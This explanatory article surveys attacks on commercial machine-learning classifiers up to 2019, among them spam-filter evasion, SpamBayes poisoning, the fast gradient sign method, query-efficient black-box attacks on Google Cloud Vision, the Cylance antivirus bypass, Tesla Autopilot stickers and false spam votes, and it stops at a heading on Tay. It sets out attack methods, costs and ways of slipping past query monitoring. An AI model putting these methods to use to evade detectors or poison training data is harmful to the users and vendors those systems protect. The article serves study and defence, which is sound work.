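# Attacks on commercial machine-learning models before GPT-2, and how monitoring was meant to detect them

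## What was a commercial machine-learning model in 2018, and how could it be attacked?

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. By 2018 companies used such models to filter email, scan files for malware, recognise objects in images and flag fraudulent payments. These models were typically classifiers, which assign an input to a category, such as spam or not spam, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors make money when a classifier errs, so they look for ways to cause errors. Adversarial machine learning is the study of their methods and the defences against them.

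### A spam filter, from training to retraining

Google's Gmail filter is a convenient example because Google staff described parts of it in public. In a product announcement, *Spam does not bring us joy*, Kumaran (2019) reported that Gmail had 1.5 billion monthly users and 5 million paying businesses, and that it blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. These are Google's own figures.

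Such a filter begins with training data, a large set of emails each labeled spam or legitimate. Developers turn every email into features, which are properties a program can measure, such as whether a given word occurs or whether the sender's domain is new. Kumaran counted thousands of potential signals in a single email.

Training then sets how much each feature counts. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked through the arithmetic for naive Bayes, a simple method that did well in early spam filters. For an email x with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the score is the logarithm of the odds that the email is spam:

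log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The term before the sum reflects how common spam is overall. Each term inside the sum reflects how much more often a feature occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, based on counts from the training data. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each class. An email whose score exceeds the threshold goes to the spam folder.

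The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Dalvi and colleagues set the required odds that an email is spam at the loss from blocking a legitimate email divided by the loss from letting a spam email through. Fawcett writes in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that blocking legitimate mail is usually far worse, since the message may be important, while a stray advertisement is only irritating. He mentions an early filter that flagged an email only when the probability of spam reached 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1. A high threshold keeps down the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

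An example with invented numbers shows how much one added word can matter. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the term before the sum is zero. An email contains three words that each occur twenty times as often in spam as in legitimate mail, and nothing else affects its score. In natural logarithms, each word adds 3.0, and the total of 9.0 exceeds the threshold of 6.9 (the logarithm of 999). The sender then adds one word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. That word subtracts 2.3, which lowers the score to 6.7, and the filter delivers the email.

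Gmail's filter in 2018 was much more elaborate, with several components that a spammer had to get past at once. Elie Bursztein, who then led Google's anti-abuse research, listed them in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018): a reputation system, a large linear classifier (which adds up weighted features, much like the formula above), a deep-learning classifier (a neural network with many layers) and some techniques that he kept secret.

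A deployed filter also goes out of date quickly. In *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, an earlier post in the same series, Bursztein reported that 97 percent of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on one day differed from those it had blocked the day before. Since most were variations on recent attacks, a model that generalises well and trains regularly can still catch them, and he advised companies to automate retraining on fresh data. Some of that data comes from users reporting messages as spam or not spam, so anyone with an account can slightly influence the next version of the filter.

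### How models reached customers

Gmail's model stayed on Google's servers, and a customer saw only where each email ended up. Antivirus vendors installed their classifiers on customers' computers as part of a product, and carmakers also put models on devices. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes a car in which a camera photographs a traffic sign, software prepares the image, and the model returns a probability for each kind of sign, after which the car brakes or drives on. Google, Microsoft and BigML also let customers send inputs to a hosted model and receive its answers through an interface called a prediction API.

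Whether a vendor can observe attacks on its model depends largely on how the model is delivered. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, observed that attackers can in most cases obtain a copy of the finished product and search it for weaknesses. They can do this on their own machines, where the vendor cannot see them. With a prediction API, every attempt passes through the vendor's servers, so the vendor can at least count it. Bursztein advised companies to return as little feedback as possible, withhold confidence values, and limit how often one account or network address can test the system. He acknowledged that a side effect was a busy black market in accounts and addresses.

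Researchers also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers. Biggio and Roli describe a grey-box attacker between the two in their July 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns*. This attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters. He can collect similar data, train a substitute model to imitate the target, and craft inputs that fool the substitute. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of an input made to fool one model to fool another as well.

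Biggio and Roli thought some claims about how little a black-box attacker needs to know were too strong. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and also needs some idea of which changes to a file could affect its output. For example, adding code that never runs won't fool a detector that monitors how programs behave.

### Where an attacker can act

Anyone can send an email, and the extra word in the example above makes it an adversarial input, meaning an input crafted so that a deployed model misclassifies it. Using such an input is called evasion, and it leaves the model unchanged. The altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose, which limits how the attacker can change it. Dalvi and colleagues noted that a spammer will not change an email so far that it no longer helps to sell his product. Similarly, disguised malware still has to run.

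An attacker who can reach the training data may change the model itself. If a filter retrains on user reports, a group with many accounts can report its own spam as legitimate to try to shift the filter's boundary between the two. Corrupting the data or feedback a model learns from is called data poisoning. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried it on Gmail. Herpig also describes entry points further up the supply chain, such as data from brokers and ready-made models that developers download and build on.

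An attacker who collects enough of a model's answers can also use them to build a copy of the model, which is called model extraction or model stealing. The copy can spare a competitor the expense of training, or serve a spammer as a substitute model for practicing evasion. Membership inference uses a model's answers to work out whether a given record was in the training data, which is a serious matter if the records are medical. A single query made for either purpose may look like any customer's, so catching the attacker can require stateful detection, which judges a query against earlier ones.

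Bursztein's post of May 2018 divides attacks on classifiers into adversarial inputs, data poisoning and model stealing. He drew on Google's anti-abuse work, so for adversarial inputs and poisoning he describes attacks that Google had met in production, while for model stealing he relies on research papers. His categories are broader than their names suggest. Poisoning includes "feedback weaponization", in which people file false complaints so that a platform penalises somebody's legitimate content. Model stealing includes membership inference, although the attacker learns a fact about the training data and doesn't obtain a model.

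Academics classified the same attacks by other criteria. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) separated "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" attacks, which do not. It also distinguished integrity attacks, which get a harmful item accepted, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

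| Where the attacker acts | Bursztein | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and Roli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live inputs | Adversarial inputs | Exploratory, against integrity | Evasion |
| Training data or feedback | Data poisoning | Causative, against integrity or availability | Poisoning, against integrity or availability |
| Returned predictions | Model stealing | Exploratory, by probing the model | Model extraction and inversion, against privacy |

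Model inversion, in the last row, means reconstructing sensitive information, such as a person's face, from a model's answers.

### Why drift is not an attack

Classifiers also fail without an attacker. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe an image classifier that does badly because the camera in use differs from the one that took the training pictures. This is data drift, a change in the distribution of live inputs relative to a baseline, usually the training data, whatever the cause. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and it can occur while the inputs stay the same. For example, Bursztein mentions the many Gmail users who sign up for a mailing list, lose interest and come to regard the same emails as spam.

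The mix and content of email drift a great deal. Fawcett cites one user's email, in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32 to 90 percent within a month. In April 2003, a wave of spam advertised playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". The wave then subsided, and the words peculiar to it soon lost most of their value for identifying spam. Fawcett treats spammers' efforts to evade filters as a separate cause of drift. Dalvi and colleagues state the difference formally. Methods for handling concept drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but not in a way that depends on the classifier. An adversary adapts to the classifier, so improving the filter provokes further changes. Herpig distinguishes attacks from accidents by intent, which cannot be determined from the distribution of inputs.

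Companies nonetheless came to watch for both with the same tools, since an attack may also disturb the statistics. Bursztein suggested an alarm for a drop in the number of detected attacks or a jump in user reports, though a drop may mean either that spammers have gone away or that they are getting through. He reported a clearer success at Google Cloud. When the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, people used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on Google's machines. Google had not foreseen abuse on that scale, but a system that looked for unusual patterns of resource use detected it because mining hardly resembles ordinary work. Barreno and colleagues had warned that attacks could be harder to notice when a model learns continuously, because the flexibility that lets it adapt to honest change also lets an attacker shape it in steps that may be too gradual to detect.

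### From the first filters to GPT-2

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between spammers and filters as a mathematical game. The spammer finds the changes that bring an email's score below the threshold with the least effort, and makes them only if delivery is worth that effort; the classifier then adjusts to this strategy. The model assumed that each side knew the other's parameters. A year later Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*. They presented algorithms that an attacker could use to reverse-engineer a linear classifier, and tested them on spam data. In March 2006 Barreno and colleagues considered attacks on machine learning more broadly, using network intrusion detection as their running example. They described their proposed defences as speculative. Several of the same Berkeley researchers then showed, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert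 Your Spam Filter* by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, that an attacker with access to 1 percent of the SpamBayes filter's training messages could make it useless. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues expanded from a 2010 talk, described the emerging field under the name it still has.

Deep networks became targets later, after a period in which some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist evasion. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 detector for malicious PDF files whose developers, in their most aggressive attack, got only 0.025 percent of malicious samples past it. That attack was suited to linear models. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers instead used the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input moves the score fastest, and evaded nonlinear classifiers as well, including neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar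 technique while studying what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer and expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Their paper appeared online in December 2013, though Biggio and Roli date it to 2014. Many later authors took it for the beginning of the field, but Biggio and Roli objected that much of the work that followed rediscovered what spam and malware researchers already knew.

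OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that generates text, in February 2019. The announcement did not change the products already on the market or the attacks on them. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight published a way to bypass Cylance's antivirus classifier, and Herpig's survey that October cites the case alongside work on face recognition, traffic signs and Tesla's Autopilot. The period of attacks on classifiers therefore extends through 2019 and ends when language models themselves become the products under attack.

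## How did attackers make a deployed model misjudge an input?

A spammer can exploit a single influential feature by adding one word typical of legitimate mail. In a photograph, one pixel usually has very little influence, so an attacker can instead change thousands of pixels slightly, each in the direction that favours the answer he wants. In 2014 researchers published a fast way to find those directions in a model whose parameters they knew. By 2018 others had fooled commercial image services without knowing the parameters. The bypass of Cylance's antivirus product in July 2019 was cruder and closer to what spammers and malware authors were already doing.

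### Why small changes add up

An attacker could change a linear classifier's output by making a small change to each of many features. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain input has a score of −1. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts that score to a probability of 0.27, so the classifier outputs "no". The attacker raises every feature that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the score, so the 1,000 changes add 2. The score is now +1 and the probability is 0.73, so the classifier outputs "yes".

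The attack depends on the direction of each change. If the attacker moved each feature up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.06. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise but fail against a deliberate change of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that, as a general rule, deliberate changes shift the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each feature, m the average size of a weight and n the number of features. With ten features, the attacker in the example would shift the score by only 0.02, but a colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 values that can be changed.

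A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read off the directions. Goodfellow and his co-authors used the gradient of the cost, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Their fast gradient sign method computes the altered input x′ as follows:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J contains one number for each feature, which is positive if raising that feature would increase the loss and negative if it would reduce it. The sign function keeps only the direction in which to move each feature, and ε limits how far any feature may move. For the linear classifier above, if the correct answer is "no", the formula gives exactly the changes described. For a neural network, the formula is an approximation because it treats the network as linear near the input.

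Attacks based on this approximation greatly raised models' error rates. A logistic regression model (a linear classifier like the one in the example) had an error rate of 1.6 percent when telling handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, its error rate rose to 99 percent. A neural network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers, so checking for low confidence would not have revealed the attack. People can see a change of 0.25 but can still read the digits. Photographs need a much smaller change. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labeled a panda as a gibbon after a change equal to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

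Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. If so, an input and its adversarial version should lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network behaves linearly. It reports that the two inputs lay in different regions, and that the network was markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The method still works on neural networks, but the reason is less settled than the arithmetic suggests. The arithmetic holds exactly for truly linear models, which were common in commercial use.

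### Attacking through a substitute model

The formula requires the model's parameters, which customers of a prediction API do not have. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) avoided this requirement by training a substitute model and relying on transfer. They assumed the attacker sees only the label the target gives each input, not probabilities.

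The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, such as ten handwritten copies of each digit. He sends them to the target, records the labels and trains a substitute on them. The substitute imitates the target poorly at first, but he can compute its gradients and use them to estimate which small changes to an input would alter the answer most. He makes a changed copy of each input, has the target label the copies and retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the set, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. When the researchers used random noise instead, their substitutes failed to learn. Once the substitute is good enough, the attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to it and sends the resulting images to the target.

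The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with an accuracy of 94.97 percent. Their substitute reached only 81.20 percent, but the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24 percent of the images they crafted on it, with ε at 0.3. They built a second substitute from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67 percent accurate, but the target misclassified 78.72 percent of its adversarial images. A substitute can therefore be bad at the task and still be useful to an attacker, provided its boundaries between classes lie near the target's.

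The researchers then repeated the attack on classifiers they had trained with Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. They tried two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression model. The percentages below are the shares of adversarial images that each target misclassified.

| Queries to the target | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
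|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

For the runs with 2,000 queries, the researchers extended only a random selection of inputs in the later rounds and reversed the direction of the steps from time to time. This saved more than two thirds of the queries and lowered the success rate only slightly. They learned from Amazon's documentation that its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain the high success rates, but they could not find out what Google used. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, describes transfer between quite different learning techniques, so an attacker does not have to guess which technique the target uses. Researchers used a similar method in 2019 against an email filter from the security company Proofpoint.

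These rates overstate the danger to finished products. The services were commercial, but the researchers had trained the models themselves, on their own accounts, with a simple public data set. They also counted any wrong digit as a success. They told all three companies about the attack.

Papernot and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training, in which a developer adds adversarial inputs to the training data, would stop the attack. Google's service did not support the method properly, so they trained a digit classifier on their own machine. When they trained it with small changes (ε of 0.15), the model resisted a direct attack fairly well. The fast gradient sign method, applied to the model itself at ε of 0.3, succeeded 10.12 percent of the time. Images crafted on a substitute model succeeded 38.54 percent of the time, even though a direct attacker knows more about the target.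 They suggest that such training flattens the gradient around familiar inputs, which hides the harmful directions without removing them. The substitute had no such training, so its gradients could still be used to find those directions. Training with larger changes (ε of 0.3) did protect the model, cutting the substitute attack's success rate to 1.31 percent, but the rate rose to 10.30 percent when the attack used an ε of 0.4, larger than the changes used in training.

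Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling, offered a more realistic target because it had trained its model on its own data. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made adversarial images using public image-recognition networks and submitted them to Clarifai, without using its answers to build a substitute. Half of the 400 images only had to produce a wrong label, and most of these succeeded. The other half were targeted, meaning that each had to produce a label the researchers had chosen in advance.

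Targeted images are harder to transfer. Among five public networks, an image crafted on one almost never produced the chosen label on another; the best rate was 4 percent. Liu and his co-authors therefore crafted each image on four networks at once, reasoning that whatever fools four different models will probably fool a fifth. The fifth network then gave the chosen label for 11 to 46 percent of the images, depending on which network was the fifth. The gain was smaller on Clarifai, where using four networks instead of one raised the share of images given labels close to the chosen one from 2 to 18 percent, and the share given labels irrelevant to the picture from 57 to 76 percent. Clarifai's labels for a picture of a dog sled altered to pass for a rose hip included "cherry", "branch" and "fruit".

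Clarifai's labels differed from those of the public networks, so the researchers judged by eye which answers were close. Their targeted images differed from the originals by a root-mean-square average of about 24 levels when crafted on one network and 31 when crafted on four, on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with roughly one level for the panda picture. When Liu and colleagues kept the changes very small, the images fooled the network used to craft them but transferred poorly to others, so an attacker without access to the target needed to make more visible changes.

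It was still unclear why transfer happens. Papernot and his co-authors found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with the target's. Liu and his co-authors found that the gradients of the large public networks were almost at right angles to one another, but that the boundaries around the correct answer nearly coincided. The two findings may be compatible, since only the substitutes had learned from the answers of the model they were compared with. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, still calls the reasons unknown, though it cites a suggestion that the vulnerability comes from the data rather than from any one kind of model. The survey also points out that the difficulty of targeted attacks does not protect spam filters and malware detectors, because with only two classes, any wrong answer about a malicious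 file is the one the attacker wants.

### Estimating the gradient by repeated queries

An attacker whose images fail to transfer can work on the target directly. If the API returns a score, he can nudge one pixel value up and then down and compare the two results. For a colour image 299 pixels square, one complete estimate of the gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many estimates. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the number by nudging all the pixels at once in random patterns:

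∇F(x) ≈ (1 / σn) Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

F is the score of the label the attacker wants, each δᵢ is a random pattern, σ sets its strength and n is the number of patterns. The patterns come in opposite pairs. A pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score. Fifty patterns gave a rough estimate of the gradient, which was enough because the attacker needs only its sign for each pixel. The attacker then changes the image slightly, estimates again and repeats.

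This fails if the API reports only its top few labels and the attacker's label is not among them. In that case, Ilyas and his co-authors started with a picture that the model already gave the desired label, and gradually changed it to resemble the picture they wanted to disguise while keeping the label on the list. For an API that returns labels without scores, they measured how often the label remained after small random changes to the picture and used that in place of a score.

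They tested all three versions on a public research network, with a randomly chosen target label for each image. The last column of the table gives the cost at a price they quote from Clarifai, at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions, without accounting for the initial allowance of 2,500 predictions.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
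| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Google's advice to return as little feedback as possible would deter many spammers, because withholding the scores made this kind of attack more than 200 times as expensive. It would not have stopped Papernot and his co-authors, who discarded the probabilities that Amazon returned, or Liu and his co-authors, who needed no answers from the model to make their images. A limit on queries would also fail against such attacks.

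Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial product trained on Google's own data. It was a harder target than the research network because Google did not publish the full list of labels, the number of labels varied from image to image, and the scores were not probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the researchers produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91 percent. "Snow" still scored 84 percent. They allowed each pixel to change by up to twice as much as in the tests on the research network. The skiers are a single example, so the success rates in the table do not cover Google's service. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, adds a second example, a picture of a rifle altered to suppress any label resembling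 "gun".

Later attacks took less effort. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) repeatedly picked a random direction and tried adding it to the image or subtracting it. Their program took fewer than 20 lines of code, and they also demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines both routes by crafting images on 20 public models and using the target's answers to improve them. In a test on 100 images, this method changed Google Cloud Vision's top label in 91 percent of cases, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Any other label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than getting a picture of skiers labeled as a dog. Detectors that look for suspicious runs of queries are far less likely to notice a customer who sends three similar pictures than one who sends thousands.

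### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. It gave each file a score from −1,000, the most malicious, to +1,000, the most benign. On July 18, 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could make it accept almost any malware. They found that the model relied heavily on strings, the pieces of text inside a program file, and that it strongly favoured one video game, which they did not name. When they appended strings from the game's main program to a malicious file, without rewriting the malware itself, the model classified the file as harmless. In an example from SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the score of a malicious version of the tool Mimikatz went from −852 to +999.

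The attack works on the same principle as the spammer's extra word, but its effect is far stronger. SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's own programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the product kept flagging them by mistake. If so, a measure against false positives created the weakness. Attackers of image classifiers have to keep their changes small so that people do not notice them, but Skylight did not have to, because hardly anyone reads the text at the end of a program file.

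Ashkenazy and Zini relied more on access to the product and patience than on mathematics. They studied the logs and code of Cylance's product, the company's patent filings and its staff's public talks, and most of this required no queries that Cylance could have counted. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week. Ashkenazy said they had wanted to test the idea of a "pure AI" defence, and that Cylance was well known and easy to download. They had also tried and failed to obtain CrowdStrike's product. He thought products from Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on machine learning to be similarly at risk, and suspected that those from Deep Instinct and Endgame might be vulnerable, but he had not tested them.

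Sources disagree on how often the method worked. In the excerpt of its post carried by the AI Incident Database, Skylight claims success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90 percent of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which publishes software vulnerabilities, gives the reported rate as about 85 percent and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50 percent. The notice does not describe the files that Cylance used, so the two rates may not be comparable. The difference hardly matters to a customer because, according to the notice, an attacker would need little effort at either rate to find a version that worked.

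BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, replied on July 21 that Skylight was wrong to call the bypass "universal". It said the technique defeated one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The full product also guarded memory and controlled which scripts and devices could run. The objection is fair, because Skylight's tests concerned the file's score, and a program that passed that check might still set off another defence. But it does not show how often the other components would have stopped the altered files.

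Cylance announced three fixes. It added controls to the software that extracts features from a file, so that tampering would not affect the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers received the update automatically, and Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that the vulnerability was "fully remediated".

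CERT Coordination Center was more doubtful in its notice of August 1. It expected the update to stop the specific strings Skylight had used and to make similar ones harder to find. But it classed the flaw as one instance of a general weakness in machine learning, for which it did not expect "an easy solution". It judged that attackers could almost certainly still fool the model through its remaining features, and that Skylight's way of finding exploitable features would probably work on other vendors' products. It inferred this from face recognition and vision systems for cars, where researchers had fooled similar networks. It acknowledged that nobody had published evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more than the structure of images does. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block known strings but attackers would easily get round this,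 and that curing the bias meant choosing new features, retraining the model and validating it again.

Skylight also drew criticism for publishing before it had told Cylance. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, noted that most researchers warn a vendor first. Ashkenazy and Zini answered that they did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. The distinction has some basis, since the program had no coding error to correct and the model was doing what its training had led it to do. Ashkenazy, Zini and the CERT Coordination Center gave customers and vendors much the same advice, which was to combine machine learning with older methods such as signatures, the stored patterns of known malware.

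### What spammers and malware authors did

Criminals had been using the same idea against Gmail. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that if an email contained the same attachment part several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. He put an invisible part first and filled it with the names of many reputable domains. Gmail then showed the recipient only the advertisement but gave its classifier the domain names as well. The spammer needed neither a gradient nor a substitute model for this attack, which Bursztein calls a variant of keyword stuffing.

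Other attackers paid for help. Bursztein reports an "explosion" of underground services that helped criminals prepare files no antivirus product would detect. Some tested a customer's malware against all the antivirus software on the market. Others sold automated packers, programs that disguise a malicious file, and guaranteed that the result would go undetected. A customer could try different disguises until no product detected the file. This is a query attack that requires no mathematics, and it suits malware better than gradient methods do, because making small changes throughout a program's bytes would usually break it. Academic researchers had automated a similar process. Ilyas and his co-authors cite a 2016 experiment in which Xu, Qi and Evans bred variants of a malicious PDF file until a classifier labeled one harmless, keeping only variants that still worked as malware.

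Bursztein wrote in the same post that it had become trivial to fool deep networks with imperceptible changes, and that no effective defence existed. His example came from the research literature, whereas the evasion he described from Google's own experience was keyword stuffing. This evidence comes from one company and concerns one kind of product, but it fits spammers' incentives, because they have no reason to compute a gradient if a hidden list of domain names works.

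### Road signs and a Tesla

Attacks on physical objects are harder, because the attacker cannot set each pixel and the camera's distance and angle keep changing. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier mistake it for a different sign, chosen by the attackers, in 100 percent of laboratory images and 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The researchers tested a classifier that names a sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene, although MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* later described the work as tricking a self-driving car. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), states in its title that the attack did not carry over to detectors, the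 systems that find signs. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a product already in use. The laboratory, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, had gained control of the Autopilot computer in a Tesla Model S and could feed images to the network that decides whether to start the wipers. Each query took at least a second, which made the usual black-box methods too slow, so the team used a search method that does not estimate gradients. With changes that people could hardly see, the team raised the network's rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204. It then started the wipers on a dry car by showing a pattern on a television in front of it. In a separate test, stickers on the road led Autopilot to steer into the opposite lane; Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reported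 that there were three stickers and that the system had coped well with worn or broken lane markings. In its replies, Tesla did not dispute that the models had misjudged what the cameras recorded, but said that drivers would not meet a television in front of the windscreen and could override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

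## How did attackers corrupt the data a model learned from?

Spammers tried to change Gmail's filter itself by reporting their own emails as "not spam", so that it would let later emails through without any disguise. The stickers and screens that fooled Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, left its models unchanged.

Webmail providers train on such reports because there are so many of them. According to *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009), most users of services like Yahoo! Mail and Gmail reported very little, but together they labeled many millions of emails a day.

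Bursztein calls the spammers' method model skewing and distinguishes it from feedback weaponization, in which attackers file false complaints about legitimate content. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a certain mark, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. By 2018 Google had seen model skewing and feedback weaponization in its own products, while the main evidence for backdoors came from a laboratory.

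### False votes for spam

According to Bursztein, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say whether any succeeded, and the count includes only attempts that Google recognised.

Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) describes an earlier alleged use of this method. Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several companies he controlled over unwanted email to users of Hotmail, its webmail service. An associate of Mizhen argued that the messages were not spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Microsoft alleged that Mizhen had created those users' accounts for that purpose.

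A spammer can also take over existing accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let their network addresses keep sending for longer. Existing methods could not detect this, so the researchers developed one that clustered accounts. It flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent.

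Poisoning does not even require false labels. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes with emails that the filter's owner would correctly label as spam. Each email contained a whole dictionary, so ordinary words began to look suspicious. SpamBayes gives every word w a raw score:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose a word occurs in 10 of 5,000 spam emails and 90 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.10, which makes an email containing it less likely to be classified as spam. The attacker then sends 100 emails that contain the word. It now occurs in 110 of 5,100 spam emails, which raises its score to 0.55. The same attack raises the scores of thousands of other words.

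SpamBayes misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail when the researchers controlled 1 percent of its training messages and filled them with 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups. The attack was larger than the 1 percent figure suggests because each attack email was very long. At 2 percent of the messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

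A narrower version blocks one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing the words he expects to find in the bid. In a test with 300 attack emails, guessing 30 percent of the words changed the filter's decision on 60 percent of the targeted emails.

At a bank or an insurer, the attacker may be on the staff. In a list of plausible attacks for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a practitioner observed that many employees, consultants and contractors can reach training data with little oversight. One of them could alter the labels so that the model learns to offer large loans or low premiums to people like himself. The practitioner suggested checking for this by running the model on the company's own staff and contractors and looking for unusually generous results, but gave no actual case of such an attack.

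### False complaints against other people

In 2017 users of the message board 4chan tried to push CNN's mobile app down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. Bursztein called it one of the most egregious attempts at feedback weaponization that Google saw that year. He also showed a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Some attackers instead give fake likes to other people's legitimate content, to hide their own activity or to get the platform to penalise innocent users.

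Feedback weaponization can succeed without corrupting a model. One-star ratings can lower an app's rank as soon as the store counts them, and a fixed rule can suspend an account after a certain number of complaints without any training. If a model learns from the complaints, the damage may last longer and spread to similar content. Bursztein's remedies therefore concern how platforms make decisions. He advised them to check whether feedback is authentic, to combine it with other signals before penalising anyone, and not to assume that the owner of a photo with hundreds of fake likes bought them.

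### Was Tay poisoned?

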